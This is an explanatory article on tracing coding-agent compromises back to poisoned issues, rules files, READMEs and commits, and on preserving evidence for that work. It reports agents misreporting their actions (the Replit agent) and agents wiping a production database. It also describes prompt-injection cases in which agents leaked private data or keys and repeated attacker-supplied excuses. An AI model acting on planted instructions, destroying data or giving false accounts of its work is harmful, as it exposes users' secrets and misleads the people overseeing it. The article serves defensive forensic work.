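# Tracing coding-agent compromises to poisoned repository files, issues and rules files

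## What a coding agent reads and how that text can direct it

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project and can edit files, run commands or call outside services. Much of the text it reads comes from people other than its user, and an attacker who plants instructions in that text can sometimes direct the agent. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents one such attack, which the security company staged with demonstration accounts. A developer who kept one public project and several private ones on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, asked an agent to look at the open issues in the public project. Issues are bug reports and requests that any account can file, and one of them contained instructions addressed to the agent. The agent read it, opened the private projects and copied details from them, including the developer's salary, into a proposed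 change to the public project, where anyone on the internet could read them.

The attack is a prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a model reads so that the model will follow it as an instruction. The payload is the harmful instruction or code, and the carrier is the file, issue, commit or package that brought it to the agent. In this case, the carrier is the issue. To trace the leaked salary back to that issue, an investigator first has to know what was in the agent's context when it acted.

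### How the context fills up

A model receives one long text, its context, and a project can affect the model's behaviour in a session only through that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex builds the context. The program around the model puts a system message first, then the definitions of the tools the model may use, then several layers of standing instructions and a note about the working directory. The user's request comes last. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The program carries out the call, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, repeating this until the model makes no more tool calls.

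Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence the agent read in a file at step 3 is still in the context at step 30, unless the session grew so long that the program replaced the earlier exchange with a summary. A harmful action can therefore come many steps after the agent read the text that led to it.

Some of the tools come from MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent access to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. With GitHub's MCP server attached, an agent can fetch an issue about as easily as it opens a local file, and the issue's text enters the context as a tool result. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, but Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

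The user's request is a very small part of what a coding agent reads. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a representative session in which a developer asks the company's agent, Claude Code, to fix a login bug. About 7,850 tokens (the word fragments that models process) are in the context before the developer types anything, including 4,200 from the system prompt and 1,800 from the project's instruction file. The request adds 45. Four source files then add 6,900, and two more instruction files load automatically because they apply to the files the agent has just opened. A test run adds another 1,200.

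The developer sees little of what the agent reads. For the largest source file, the terminal shows one line with the file's name, while the model receives 2,400 tokens of content. The developer's memory of a session is therefore weak evidence of what the agent read, so investigators look for a session trace, the ordered record of what the agent was asked, what it read, which tools it called and what it wrote in one run.

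### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Codex assigns each item in its context a role, ranked from system through developer and user down to assistant. The ranking indicates how much weight the model should give an item. This helps somewhat, but the model can still act on text in a low-ranking item. The labels also do not always show who wrote the text. Anthropic explains that Claude Code delivers a project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions, as a user message immediately after the system prompt. Text that a colleague or an intruder added to that file can therefore arrive under the same label as what the developer types.

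Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a search box and the database runs them. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass along the visitor's input so that the database can never interpret it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and doesn't treat commands and data differently as a database does. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its own, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is slightly more hopeful. It treats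 separating instructions from data as an open research problem, though it classes most current methods as best-effort heuristics.

Models don't obey every instruction they read. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, collected 43 real attacks from GitHub issues and pull requests and replayed them against five recent models. Four models carried out none of the attacks, and the fifth, a small, fast model from OpenAI, carried out eight (19%). Each model gave a single response and had only mock tools, so the figures are a rough guide to live systems. But they show that a planted instruction in an agent's context may have had no effect, so an investigator who finds one still has to connect it to the harm.

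Whether an agent follows an injected instruction also depends on which file contains it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same injection in different files and counted only the runs in which the agent read it. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed a reconnaissance instruction 86% of the time when it was in a README (the file that introduces a project), 61% in a TODO file, 30% in a data file and 19% in a code file. For other instructions, such as one to delete files, the rate was zero in every location.

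In their tests with office and banking tools, GPT-5.4 ignored the injected text in about two thirds of the cases where it read an injection and did not carry it out. It flagged or rejected the text in the other third. Investigators tracing a compromise therefore can't treat an agent's failure to mention a suspicious passage as evidence that it never read the passage.

### The Git and GitHub terms that tracing needs

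Most software projects record their history with a program called Git. A repository contains the project's files and that history, which is a series of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the files with an author's name, a date, a message and a reference to the commit before it. Git computes an identifier, called the commit hash, from these contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so each hash identifies one exact version. The hash can still be used to find a commit after someone has deleted the branch that contained it.

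A branch is a movable name for the newest commit in a line of work. A tag is a name that normally stays on one commit, and projects use tags to mark releases.

Anyone on GitHub can fork a public project, which copies the repository to their own account. They can then change the copy and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the new commits into the original. A workflow is an automated job that a repository runs on an event such as a new issue or pull request. It may run tests or publish a release, and increasingly it starts an agent. Workflows often have an access token, a credential that lets a program act on a repository or publish a package. If a project lets any new issue start a workflow, and the workflow starts an agent that can use a token, only two automatic steps separate a stranger's text from the project's credentials.

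### Who can write to a carrier, and when the agent reads it

A rules file is a project file, such as .cursor/rules, copilot-instructions.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads as standing guidance. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, places the contents of the rules that apply at the start of the model's context. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. These files usually sit in the repository, so an attacker needs write access, or a maintainer who merges the change, to poison one. Attackers also have an easier way in, because developers copy ready-made rules from public collections, as Karliner (2025) points out in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*. Once in place, a poisoned file affects the sessions of everyone on the team, and it often survives when someone forks the project.

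The loading rules have exceptions that can mislead an investigator. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory only when the agent works with a file there. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files, with nested imports to a depth of four, so the instruction may be in a file that nobody thinks of as a rules file. When Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md automatically, it strips block-level HTML comments (notes that web pages do not display), but the agent sees those comments if it opens the same file with its reading tool. And because Claude Code does not re-read the main file at every turn, the version on disk after an incident may differ from the one the agent received.

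**Issues and pull requests** on a public repository can normally come from any account. An agent reads them when a workflow passes them on, often moments after they are filed, or when a developer asks about them. It is typically the maintainers' own agent, which labels new issues or reviews proposed changes and may have access to a token. GitHub does not show HTML comments on the page, but most agents receive the raw text, so an agent can read text that the maintainer doesn't see.

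Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text of this sort and found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. All but four were in issues. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attackers could have learned only by reading the project's workflow files. They did not count instructions in plain sight, so the true number of attacks is higher by an unknown amount.

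**Ordinary files and packages.** The agent reads everything else in a project on demand. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists README files, source code comments and command output among the routes for injected text, and a doctored test program can inject text by printing it. Any contributor whose changes get merged can write to these files, and a package's author may be someone the project's maintainers have never dealt with. Whether the agent reads a given file depends on the task and the model. In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its runs, compared with 77 to 88% for code and data files.

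Setup instructions are an especially good place to hide an attack, because a developer who asks an agent to install something wants it to follow them. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested this by adding harmful instructions to 500 real README files, and the attacks leaked private data up to 85% of the time on a commercial agent. The payload can also sit outside the repository, where a search of the project's files for malicious code would turn up nothing obvious. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration of this by Mozilla's 0DIN team, in which routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch a command from an internet address record and run it, which opened the developer's machine to remote control.

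Some project files can do damage without misleading the model. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines code that can run after a developer marks a project as trusted and before the agent receives its first request. If such code caused a compromise, searching for text that misled the model would waste time.

### Demonstrations and incidents

Four published cases together cover rules files, issues and commits. Two are demonstrations in which researchers planted the payload themselves, and the other two are incidents involving an outside attacker.

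| Case | Date | Carrier | Harmful action | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor and Copilot rules files | March 2025 | Rules file with invisible characters | The agent added an outside script to a new web page | Demonstration |
| GitHub's MCP server | May 2025 | Issue in a public repository | The agent copied private data into a public pull request | Demonstration |
| Amazon Q Developer | July 2025 | Commit to the source code of an editor extension | The released extension held a prompt to wipe files and disrupt cloud resources | Incident |
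| Cline | 2026 | Title of an issue | An attacker published an unauthorised package | Incident |

A demonstration can establish that an attack route works, but not whether an attacker used it in another project. Karliner wrote the poisoned rule, asked Cursor for a simple web page and then looked for the script in the result. Invariant Labs filed the issue, typed the request and kept the full trace of the session. In both cases the researchers knew the payload and which text carried it before any harm occurred, so they could follow the chain forward. Someone investigating an incident starts from the harm, such as a leaked credential or a release that nobody on the team made, and has to work backward. By then the agent may have read dozens of texts, any of which someone may since have edited or deleted, and there may be no session trace.

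An attacker's motives do not determine which type a case belongs to. In *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, Lazzaro (2025) reports that the person behind the Amazon Q compromise apparently wanted to expose the company's "security theater" rather than destroy anything, and Amazon says that no customer resources were affected. The altered extension was still publicly available for two days, and Amazon had to find out for itself how the prompt had got in.

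## What has to be shown before a file or issue is named as the cause

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent also uploads a file of cloud credentials to an unfamiliar server. A colleague searches the repository and finds a sentence in a setup document that tells coding agents to upload that file. Finding the sentence doesn't show that the document caused the upload. Someone may have added the sentence afterward. The agent may never have opened the document, or it may have ignored the sentence and followed the same instruction in an issue.

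To name the document as the cause, an investigator has to establish five things, and each depends on a different record.

| What has to be shown | Record that can show it | What an investigator can say without that record |
|---|---|---|
| The payload existed at the time | The commit that contains it, with a date from the hosting service; for an issue, a copy from before any edit | The payload was there when someone looked |
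| The agent read that version | A session trace that includes the text the agent received | The agent could have read it |
| The action matches the instruction | The tool call in the trace, or the affected system's own log | The agent read a hostile instruction, and harm occurred around the same time |
| The action would not have happened without the text | A replay test | The agent read an instruction to do this and then did it |
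| The payload entered by a known route | The pull request, push or account activity that introduced it | This file carried the payload, but nobody knows how it got there |

A team needs all five only before it states publicly what caused the upload or stops looking for other carriers. It should revoke the credentials as soon as it learns of the upload, and remove the sentence as soon as someone finds it.

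### What the records can and cannot show

A commit hash establishes what the text was, but not when it arrived. Git takes a commit's date from the computer that made the commit, so an attacker can set it to anything. The arrival date has to come from a party the attacker doesn't control, such as the hosting service that received the commit. The original text of an issue is harder to establish because its author can edit it, so the current text may differ from what the agent read.

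The best evidence of what the agent read is a trace with the full result of each tool call, which an investigator can compare with the file at a particular commit. A trace with only the file's name shows that the agent opened the file, but the agent may have received only part of a long file. Text can also reach a model without the agent opening any file. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the code editor Windsurf that put file names into the prompt, so an attacker could write the instruction in a file name.

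Matching the action to the instruction takes some judgement, because payloads often describe a goal and leave the agent to choose the commands. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five combinations of editor and model received the same instruction about a file of login keys. Four carried it out with differing commands, and the fifth ignored it. An investigator should therefore compare effects and distinctive details. For example, an upload to an address that appears only in the setup document is a close match, while deleting a temporary folder is a poor one because agents often do that unprompted.

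One action can also have more than one source. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a tool call in which the choice of tool traces back to a policy and the reservation number to a different part of the session. In the credentials case, an investigator would ask separately why the agent uploaded anything and where it got the address. If the address appears only in an issue, the setup document is at most part of the explanation.

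The malicious step that someone notices may be the last of several. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. An instruction on the release page leads the agent to register an attacker's login key and, three malicious calls later, to clear its own working memory. Between these calls, the agent continues the user's task. An auditor who explained only the cleared memory would leave the attacker's key in place.

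### Carrier, weakness and attacker

The carrier, the weakness that let the payload in and the person who planted it are separate findings, and an investigator may be sure of one while knowing nothing about another. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the carrier was a public issue. The weakness was that one agent could read strangers' issues, open private repositories and publish to a public one in the same session. Deleting the issue would have left that weakness in place, and any other account could have filed a new issue.

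The evidence about who planted the payload is usually the weakest. An issue shows which account filed it, but someone may have stolen that account or created it for the attack. Git records whatever author name the committer's computer supplies. The person who added a payload to a repository may not have known it was there. A maintainer might merge a pull request without noticing a hidden line, or a developer might copy a rules file from a public collection. In the second case, the project's history leads only to the developer, so the search for the attacker has to continue in the collection.

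### How to run a replay test

Whether the upload depended on the sentence turns on what would have happened in the same session without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but an investigator can estimate it with a replay test, which runs the agent repeatedly with the suspect text and repeatedly without it, and compares how often the harm occurs. A single pair of runs is not enough, because a model's output is partly random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports a distribution of outcomes for each change it makes to a session.

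The largest set of such tests comes from Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the cause named in the report, and defined the effect of that cause as

Pr(harm | cause present) − Pr(harm | cause removed),

where the experimenter decides whether the cause is there. One of the incidents took place in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. In the rebuilt project, the software tests use the production database, and in the control they use a temporary one. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Nobody had attacked the Replit agent, but the same design works for planted text.

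To restore the agent's starting point, the investigator checks out the commit it was working on, adds any uncommitted changes, and restores issues and web pages as they read at the time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) sets a strict standard for this, with software that repeats every recorded action and confirms that each result is byte-for-byte identical before it changes anything. Live web services won't return results that match so exactly, so the investigator may have to feed the recorded results for outside material back to the agent.

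To test whether a file or issue caused the compromise, an investigator has to replay the suspect text word for word and in its original place. Guo and colleagues showed how much an injection's position affects whether an agent follows it. Wording matters at least as much. When Liu and colleagues tested 20 payloads in Cursor, 15 worked in their original form. None worked after the researchers removed a heading that declared the step mandatory, although the request itself was unchanged. An investigator who edits a payload before replaying it could easily rule out the file that caused the compromise.

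**The investigator needs to use the same model version, program and settings.** The result depends on the program as well as the model. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacks in the same study succeeded 76.8% of the time in Cursor and 41.1% in GitHub Copilot. The investigator also needs the original request, the same tools and the same rules about which commands run without approval. If the editor chose the model automatically, the trace has to show which model it used.

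**The replay should run in a copy isolated from real credentials.** The copy should be on a separate machine, with fake credentials and a dummy server that receives anything the agent tries to send. Isolation can also make the harm impossible. If the copy has no credentials file, the agent can't upload one, and every run will look clean. Wang and colleagues guard against this with a script that takes the harmful action, to confirm that the action is possible and that their check detects it. They also run reckless agents in the control, where no harm should follow.

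The investigator needs a second version without the suspect text, and a comparison of the two should show no other difference. Replacing the text with a neutral passage of similar length is better than leaving a gap, because it keeps the rest of the context in place. The investigator also has to look for duplicates, because if the attacker put the same instruction in an issue, removing it from the setup document may not change the agent's behaviour.

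**Investigators should define harm in advance and use a program to check for it.** *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, checks its coding scenarios by testing whether the agent ran the target command or modified the expected files. This is safer than relying on the agent's final message, which may not match what it did.

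The investigator should run both versions repeatedly, compare the results, and record in each run whether the agent read the suspect text. Guo and colleagues found that some models rarely open README files, so a model could easily complete 20 clean runs with a poisoned README without ever seeing the payload. Starting each replay just after the agent has read the text avoids this problem, but the test then no longer measures how likely the agent was to read it.

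*AgentSentry* (2026) also varies the user's request. It pairs the original request or a neutral substitute with the original tool result or a cleaned one, giving four conditions. If the agent still attempts the upload when the neutral request replaces the one to fix the test, the tool result is causing the action. If the upload requires the original request but still occurs after the tool result is cleaned, the investigator should look for another cause.

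### How many replays are enough

What has to be shown depends on how often the payload works. The best-known figures for coding agents come from a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, who built a testing system called AIShellJack. They wrote 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and placed them in rules files for five real codebases. They then asked Cursor or GitHub Copilot, both able to run commands without approval, to refactor the code, and logged the commands that followed. When Cursor selected the model automatically, 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the codebase. They also compared editors and models on one codebase, where the lowest success rate was 41.1%, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

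A program classified each attack as a success or failure by comparing the commands the agent ran with the expected ones. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found the program 99.1% accurate. However, the study reports no control runs without a payload. These would have made the figures easier to interpret, because the matching rule could count even a partial overlap between commands as a success, and agents that refactor code often search and list files anyway.

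If a payload works 41% of the time, the chance that it fails six times in a row is 0.59⁶, or about 4%. If it works 84% of the time, the chance that it fails twice in a row is 0.16², or about 2.6%. A payload that works less often therefore needs more replays before a run of clean results is strong evidence that it wasn't the cause.

| Chance that the payload works in one run | Clean replays needed before chance is an unlikely explanation (under 5%) | Probability of that many clean replays |
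|---|---|---|
| 84% | 2 | 2.6% |
| 41% | 6 | 4.2% |
| 19% | 15 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 59 | 4.8% |

An investigator shouldn't simply take a row from this table, because AIShellJack ran each test once. Its 41% is an average over 314 payloads, and a particular payload might work every time or one time in fifty. It is safer to ask which rates the clean replays rule out. Six clean replays make a success rate above about 40% implausible, but a payload that works 10% of the time would produce six clean replays more than half the time. Wang and colleagues report their clean results this way, putting the upper limit on the harm rate at about 20% after 15 harmless sessions and about 11% after 30.

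When some replays do produce the harm, the main evidence is the comparison with the control. Suppose the agent uploads the file in eight of ten runs with the sentence and in none of ten without it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this lopsided if the sentence made no difference. There are 125,970 ways to choose which eight of the 20 runs are harmful, and in 45 of them all eight are runs with the sentence. The probability is therefore 45/125,970, or about 0.0004. It is one-sided because the investigator is asking only whether the sentence makes the harm more likely.

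Ten runs with the suspect file or issue and ten without it are enough to detect a strong effect but not a weak one. If four runs with it are harmful and none without it are, the probability of that split arising by chance is 0.043. With three harmful runs, it is 0.105. With 30 runs on each side, the probability is 0.026 for five harmful runs against none.

Agents also do damage unprompted, so some control runs without the suspect sentence may be harmful too. If the agent uploads the file in eight of ten runs with the sentence and two of ten without it, a one-sided Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.012, so the sentence probably has an effect. But the agent could have made the original upload even without the sentence. If the true rates are 80% and 20%, at least three quarters of the harmful runs with the sentence would not have been harmful without it. That supports saying the sentence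 "probably caused" the upload, which is a weaker claim than control runs with no uploads would allow.

Testing many passages also makes a false accusation more likely. An investigator who tests 20 innocent passages and accepts any result below 0.05 will wrongly blame one on average. The simplest correction multiplies each probability by the number of passages tested. After this correction, the eight-to-none result is still well below 0.05, at about 0.007, but the four-to-none result is not.

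Newer measurements suggest that investigators should plan for lower rates than AIShellJack's. Wang and colleagues found that, across all their rebuilt incidents, agents running on five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, against at most 1% in the controls. The rate for injected instructions alone is probably lower, because for every model the incidents without an attacker produced more harm than the prompt injections. Most of the models in Nakibly and Babo's replays followed no injections. For a current model, 30 runs on each side is therefore a more sensible starting point than ten. The cost is modest, since Wang and colleagues built their replications for $3.28 each.

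### Methods that score passages of the context

An agent may have read dozens of texts before the harmful action, and running 60 replays for each would take a long time. Attribution methods narrow down which texts to test by scoring how much each passage contributed to a particular output.

One way to test a passage is to remove it and measure how much less likely the model becomes to produce the output. This fails when an attacker has planted the instruction more than once, because the remaining copies still have their effect. Testing each passage on its own avoids that problem but misses instructions that work only in combination. Shapley values, from game theory, address both problems by averaging a passage's contribution over many combinations of the others, but they require a lot of computation.

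*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces that work by searching in stages. It scores groups of passages, discards the lower-scoring half, splits the remaining groups and repeats until only single passages are left. On one question-answering dataset, it found 89% of the planted texts.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which reflect how strongly each word of the output draws on each word of the input. Averaging these weights over a passage works poorly because a few words receive most of the attention, and multiple planted copies split it between them. AttnTrace therefore uses only the five highest-scoring tokens in a passage and repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets of the context.

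In the AttnTrace tests on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, 95% of the passages AttnTrace picked out were planted, compared with 80% for TracLLM. On a prompt-injection dataset with contexts of about 11,000 words, AttnTrace reached 99% in about 22 seconds, and TracLLM reached 94% in about 404 seconds. Removing one passage at a time reached only 17% on that dataset, because the researchers had planted each instruction five times.

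*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for text that resembles an injected instruction and doesn't fit its surroundings. It needs no access to the model the attacker targeted. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, it recovered 96% of the injected words in the banking tasks but only 73% in those set in the messaging program Slack. It did much worse on long contexts in the AttnTrace researchers' tests, where about 1,093 of the roughly 1,173 tokens it marked per case were not part of the injection. Even a correct result from PromptLocate shows only that a payload was present, since the model may have ignored it.

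These three methods were tested mostly on question answering and document tasks. *AgentTracer* is closer to what an investigator of a coding agent needs, because it starts from a suspicious tool call and works backward through the log. It first infers from the user's request which operations, targets and limits the user authorised. It then marks the calls that fall outside these, links them through the agent's recorded reasoning and follows the links back to the outside text where they began. Yao and colleagues tested it on logs of successful attacks mixed with 9,000 harmless tool calls, and it identified the entry point 94.17% of the time. It needs complete logs that the attacker could not alter, including the agent's reasoning, and many real incidents leave no such logs.

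All of these figures come from researchers testing their own methods. *AttnTrace* tested TracLLM on the same data as its own method, so those two results are comparable, but *PromptLocate* and *AgentTracer* used other data. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) points out that there was no consistent way to compare such methods across different kinds of agent behaviour, and proposes a benchmark for it. For now, scores of 94% and 95% in different papers do not show that two methods are equally good.

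Text can also influence a harmful action without being to blame for it, and more accurate tests of influence would not remove this difficulty. If someone deletes the bug report that prompted the developer's request, the agent may never start work and so never upload the credentials, even though the report didn't ask for the upload. Yao and colleagues make this objection to methods that remove text and watch for changes, and *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that causal signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack. *AttriGuard* (2026) distinguishes ordinary work, where the user's request is the main cause of the next action and outside text supplies facts and details, from an injection, where the outside text determines what the agent sets out to do. An investigator therefore has to compare the action with the instruction as well as test whether the action depended on the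 text.

Some methods combine scoring with removal. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) reports the passage that best explains an output and, separately, the smallest piece of text whose removal stops it. The scored passage is a good lead, but the removal test is better evidence. For a coding agent, that test means replaying the run without the suspect text.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

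An agent's own explanation of why it uploaded the file is unreliable evidence of the cause. A language model answers this question as it does any other, by generating plausible text from its context, and it has no reliable record of the computation that led to the upload. In a new session, it also lacks the original context.

Models do badly when asked to cite the passages behind their own answers. *AttnTrace* tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and on its three prompt-injection datasets only 21% to 25% of the passages the model cited were the planted ones. Larger models may do better, but *TracLLM* found that an attacker can also plant instructions that make a model cite the wrong passages.

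An attacker can even write the agent's explanation in advance. In one scenario of the public competition, entrants had to make a coding agent run a destructive command, and scored higher if the agent presented it as a cleanup step that the project recommended. In a test by Liu and colleagues, Cursor announced that it would collect the project's secret keys and send them to an outside server for "debugging purposes", the excuse supplied in the payload.

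An agent's account of what it did can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues use a program to determine whether harm has occurred, partly because agents misreport their actions, as the Replit agent did.

Reasoning that the agent recorded during the session is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, the agent correctly said that it was following instructions in the rules file. *TRACE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures, uses such statements as its main signal because they often identify the source behind a decision. If a distinctive phrase from the payload appears in the agent's reasoning, that is good evidence that the agent read the payload, and it shows which file to test first. The replay is still needed to test whether the agent would have acted differently without that file.

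### When the original model is no longer available

Companies withdraw models, sometimes within months, so the model involved may no longer be available when an investigation begins. The records of what the payload was, whether the agent read it and what the agent did next are unaffected, but an exact replay may be impossible unless the model was open and someone kept a copy of its weights.

If the original model is no longer available, the investigator can replay the session on the closest available models. If a newer model also uploads the file when the sentence is present, and never when it is absent, then the sentence can direct agents of this kind and is more likely to have directed the original one. If the newer model doesn't upload the file, that is much weaker evidence against the sentence. Newer models often resist injections that older ones followed, so the original model may well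 have followed a sentence that its successor ignores.

Some attribution methods can help because they need only the saved context and output. AttnTrace used Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in to trace answers from models whose internals were not accessible. For GPT-5, the stand-in found 92% of the planted passages on one dataset, and deleting the passages it picked cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. That deletion test required running GPT-5 again, so with a retired model the stand-in's ranking remains an informed guess. An investigator can still write that the agent read an instruction to upload the credentials and then uploaded them to the address in the instruction, as long as the trace shows both.

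## Which records survive and which to secure first

When the agent in the credentials example uploads the file, its session may still be open on the developer's screen. A month later, the session trace may be gone, someone may have edited or deleted the issue, and GitHub will have discarded its record of who cloned the repository. After revoking the credentials, the team should copy the evidence before cleaning anything up, starting with the records that will disappear soonest.

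| Order | Record | What can destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The running session and its trace | Closing the session, restarting the machine, the end of a workflow job |
| 2 | Local logs of the editor or command-line tool | Automatic clean-up (after 30 days in Claude Code) or a purge command |
| 3 | Workflow logs and caches | Expiry (logs last 90 days by default) or deletion |
| 4 | The issue or pull request, with its edit history | An edit or deletion |
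| 5 | The repository, with its branches, tags and pull requests | A rewritten history, a deleted branch or fork |
| 6 | The published package | Removal from the registry |
| 7 | The hosting provider's audit logs | Expiry (after 180 days on GitHub) |

GitHub keeps Git events, such as clones and pushes, for only seven days, and its interface for Copilot session data returns only the last 48 hours. An administrator should therefore export both on the first day, while a colleague deals with the developer's machine. Hashing each copied file straight away also helps the team show later that nobody has changed it.

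### The session and the tool's own logs

The developer should leave the session open and stop typing, because in a long session one more question could make the program replace earlier exchanges with a summary.

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session under `~/.claude/projects/` on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude directory*, the transcript includes anything that passes through a tool, such as file contents and command output. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and a user can shorten that to one day. It deletes them during ordinary sessions, so opening the program to investigate could delete a transcript that has just reached the limit. Recent versions keep transcripts from the Claude desktop app indefinitely unless someone sets a limit.

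Transcripts are plain text, protected only by file permissions. An attacker who controlled the developer's account could have altered them, and a copy may contain the leaked credentials. The agent's helper scripts may be in a separate scratchpad folder in the system's temporary directory, which a restart can clear.

Some sessions leave no transcript, either because a setting stops Claude Code from writing one or because someone ran `claude purge` on the project. If such a session is still running, its memory may hold the only local copy of the conversation. The `/heapdump` command saves that memory to a file. The file contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held.

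Anthropic also keeps session data on its own servers. Its *Data usage* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for companies. For individual users, the period is 30 days if they don't allow training on their data and five years if they do. Organisations with a zero-retention agreement have no server copy, and deleting a session in the web version permanently removes its event data.

Cursor's records are less well documented. bluequbits' *Inside Cursor's Agent Traces* (2026), one user's inspection of the program's files, found two local databases. One logs each piece of code the AI writes, and the other holds the entire chat history. A reply to Erick's forum question about where to find the history points to the `workspaceStorage` folder in Cursor's user data. These records may last longer than Claude Code's, because the bug report *State.vscdb grew from 3.1 GB → 97 GB (macOS)* describes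 no sign of automatic clean-up.

Cursor's cloud agents run on the company's machines. In a reply in the forum thread *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, Cursor said it stores the agents' transcripts and snapshots of their virtual machines. Users can archive these sessions but can't delete them themselves, and Cursor had not yet set a retention limit when it replied. If Cursor agrees to hand over a snapshot, a replay test could also start from it.

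GitHub's audit log covers what Copilot agents do on the GitHub website but, according to GitHub, omits the prompts a developer sends from a local program. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced a fuller record in July, with prompts, responses and tool calls from all Copilot clients. This record is available only to enterprise customers that manage their employees' accounts, and an administrator has to turn it on. GitHub can stream the records to the customer's own logging system, which avoids the 48-hour limit.

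Even a streamed record may be incomplete. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains that GitHub trims request or response text to fit a 1 MB limit per record and marks the record as `truncated`. An investigator should check for that mark before concluding that the agent never received a particular passage.

### Records held by GitHub and the package registry

If the agent ran in a workflow on GitHub's machines, GitHub destroys the machine when the job ends and keeps only the workflow log, according to its *Investigation tools*. The log contains what each step printed, with secrets masked. It omits network calls and file changes that no step printed, so if the workflow doesn't print the agent's tool calls, the log may show little more than that the agent ran. Owners can extend the log's 90-day retention period to as much as 400 days. Projects that run workflows on their own machines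 may also have network and system logs.

Workflows can save files in a cache for later runs. An attacker who alters a cached file in one run may affect a later one, so the investigator should copy a suspect cache before anyone clears it.

Investigators should save an issue as raw text so that the copy includes any hidden HTML comments. A mirror clone of the repository (`git clone --mirror`) copies all branches and tags, along with the commits in pull requests. It misses commits that no branch, tag or pull request points to any longer, so investigators have to save those separately by hash. For a package, they should download the exact published file and note its checksum and publication time, since registries tend to remove malicious versions quickly.

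The audit log's contents depend on the customer's plan and on settings chosen before the incident. Free and Team accounts can't see Git events. Enterprise customers can stream the log to their own storage and have it show IP addresses, but they have to set up both in advance. *Version Control DFIR*, by the security company Wiz, describes an attacker who used a stolen token to clone repositories that contained secrets. Because of the seven-day limit, GitHub no longer had complete records of the clones when Wiz investigated. Nobody could tell which repositories the attacker had taken, so the customer had to replace credentials across the whole organisation.

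Clone events are also easy to miss before they expire. Token Security's *From a ChatGPT slip to full GitHub access* points out that the audit log's web page doesn't show them, so an investigator has to get them through GitHub's API, an export or a stream.

### Recovering deleted issues and commits

In January 2025, GitHub cut the history in its public events feed from 90 days to 30, as its *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024) had announced. GH Archive, an independent project, has recorded public GitHub events since 2011 and offers them as hourly files and as a database on Google BigQuery. Its record of a newly opened issue includes the issue itself, and that copy doesn't change if someone later edits or deletes the original.

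GitHub's event feed has no event for editing an issue. GitHub lists events for opening, closing, labelling and assigning issues, among others, but for comments it lists only creation. Each of these events includes the issue's text at that time, so if a maintainer labels an issue a day after it was opened, the archive should gain a second copy. Comparing the copies can show that the text changed between the two dates, but the archive won't show an edit that someone made and reversed between two events.

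A push event includes the hashes of the branch's newest commit before and after the push. Events for new tags and branches have no hash, so in the Amazon Q case GH Archive's records showed that a deleted tag had existed but not which commit it pointed to.

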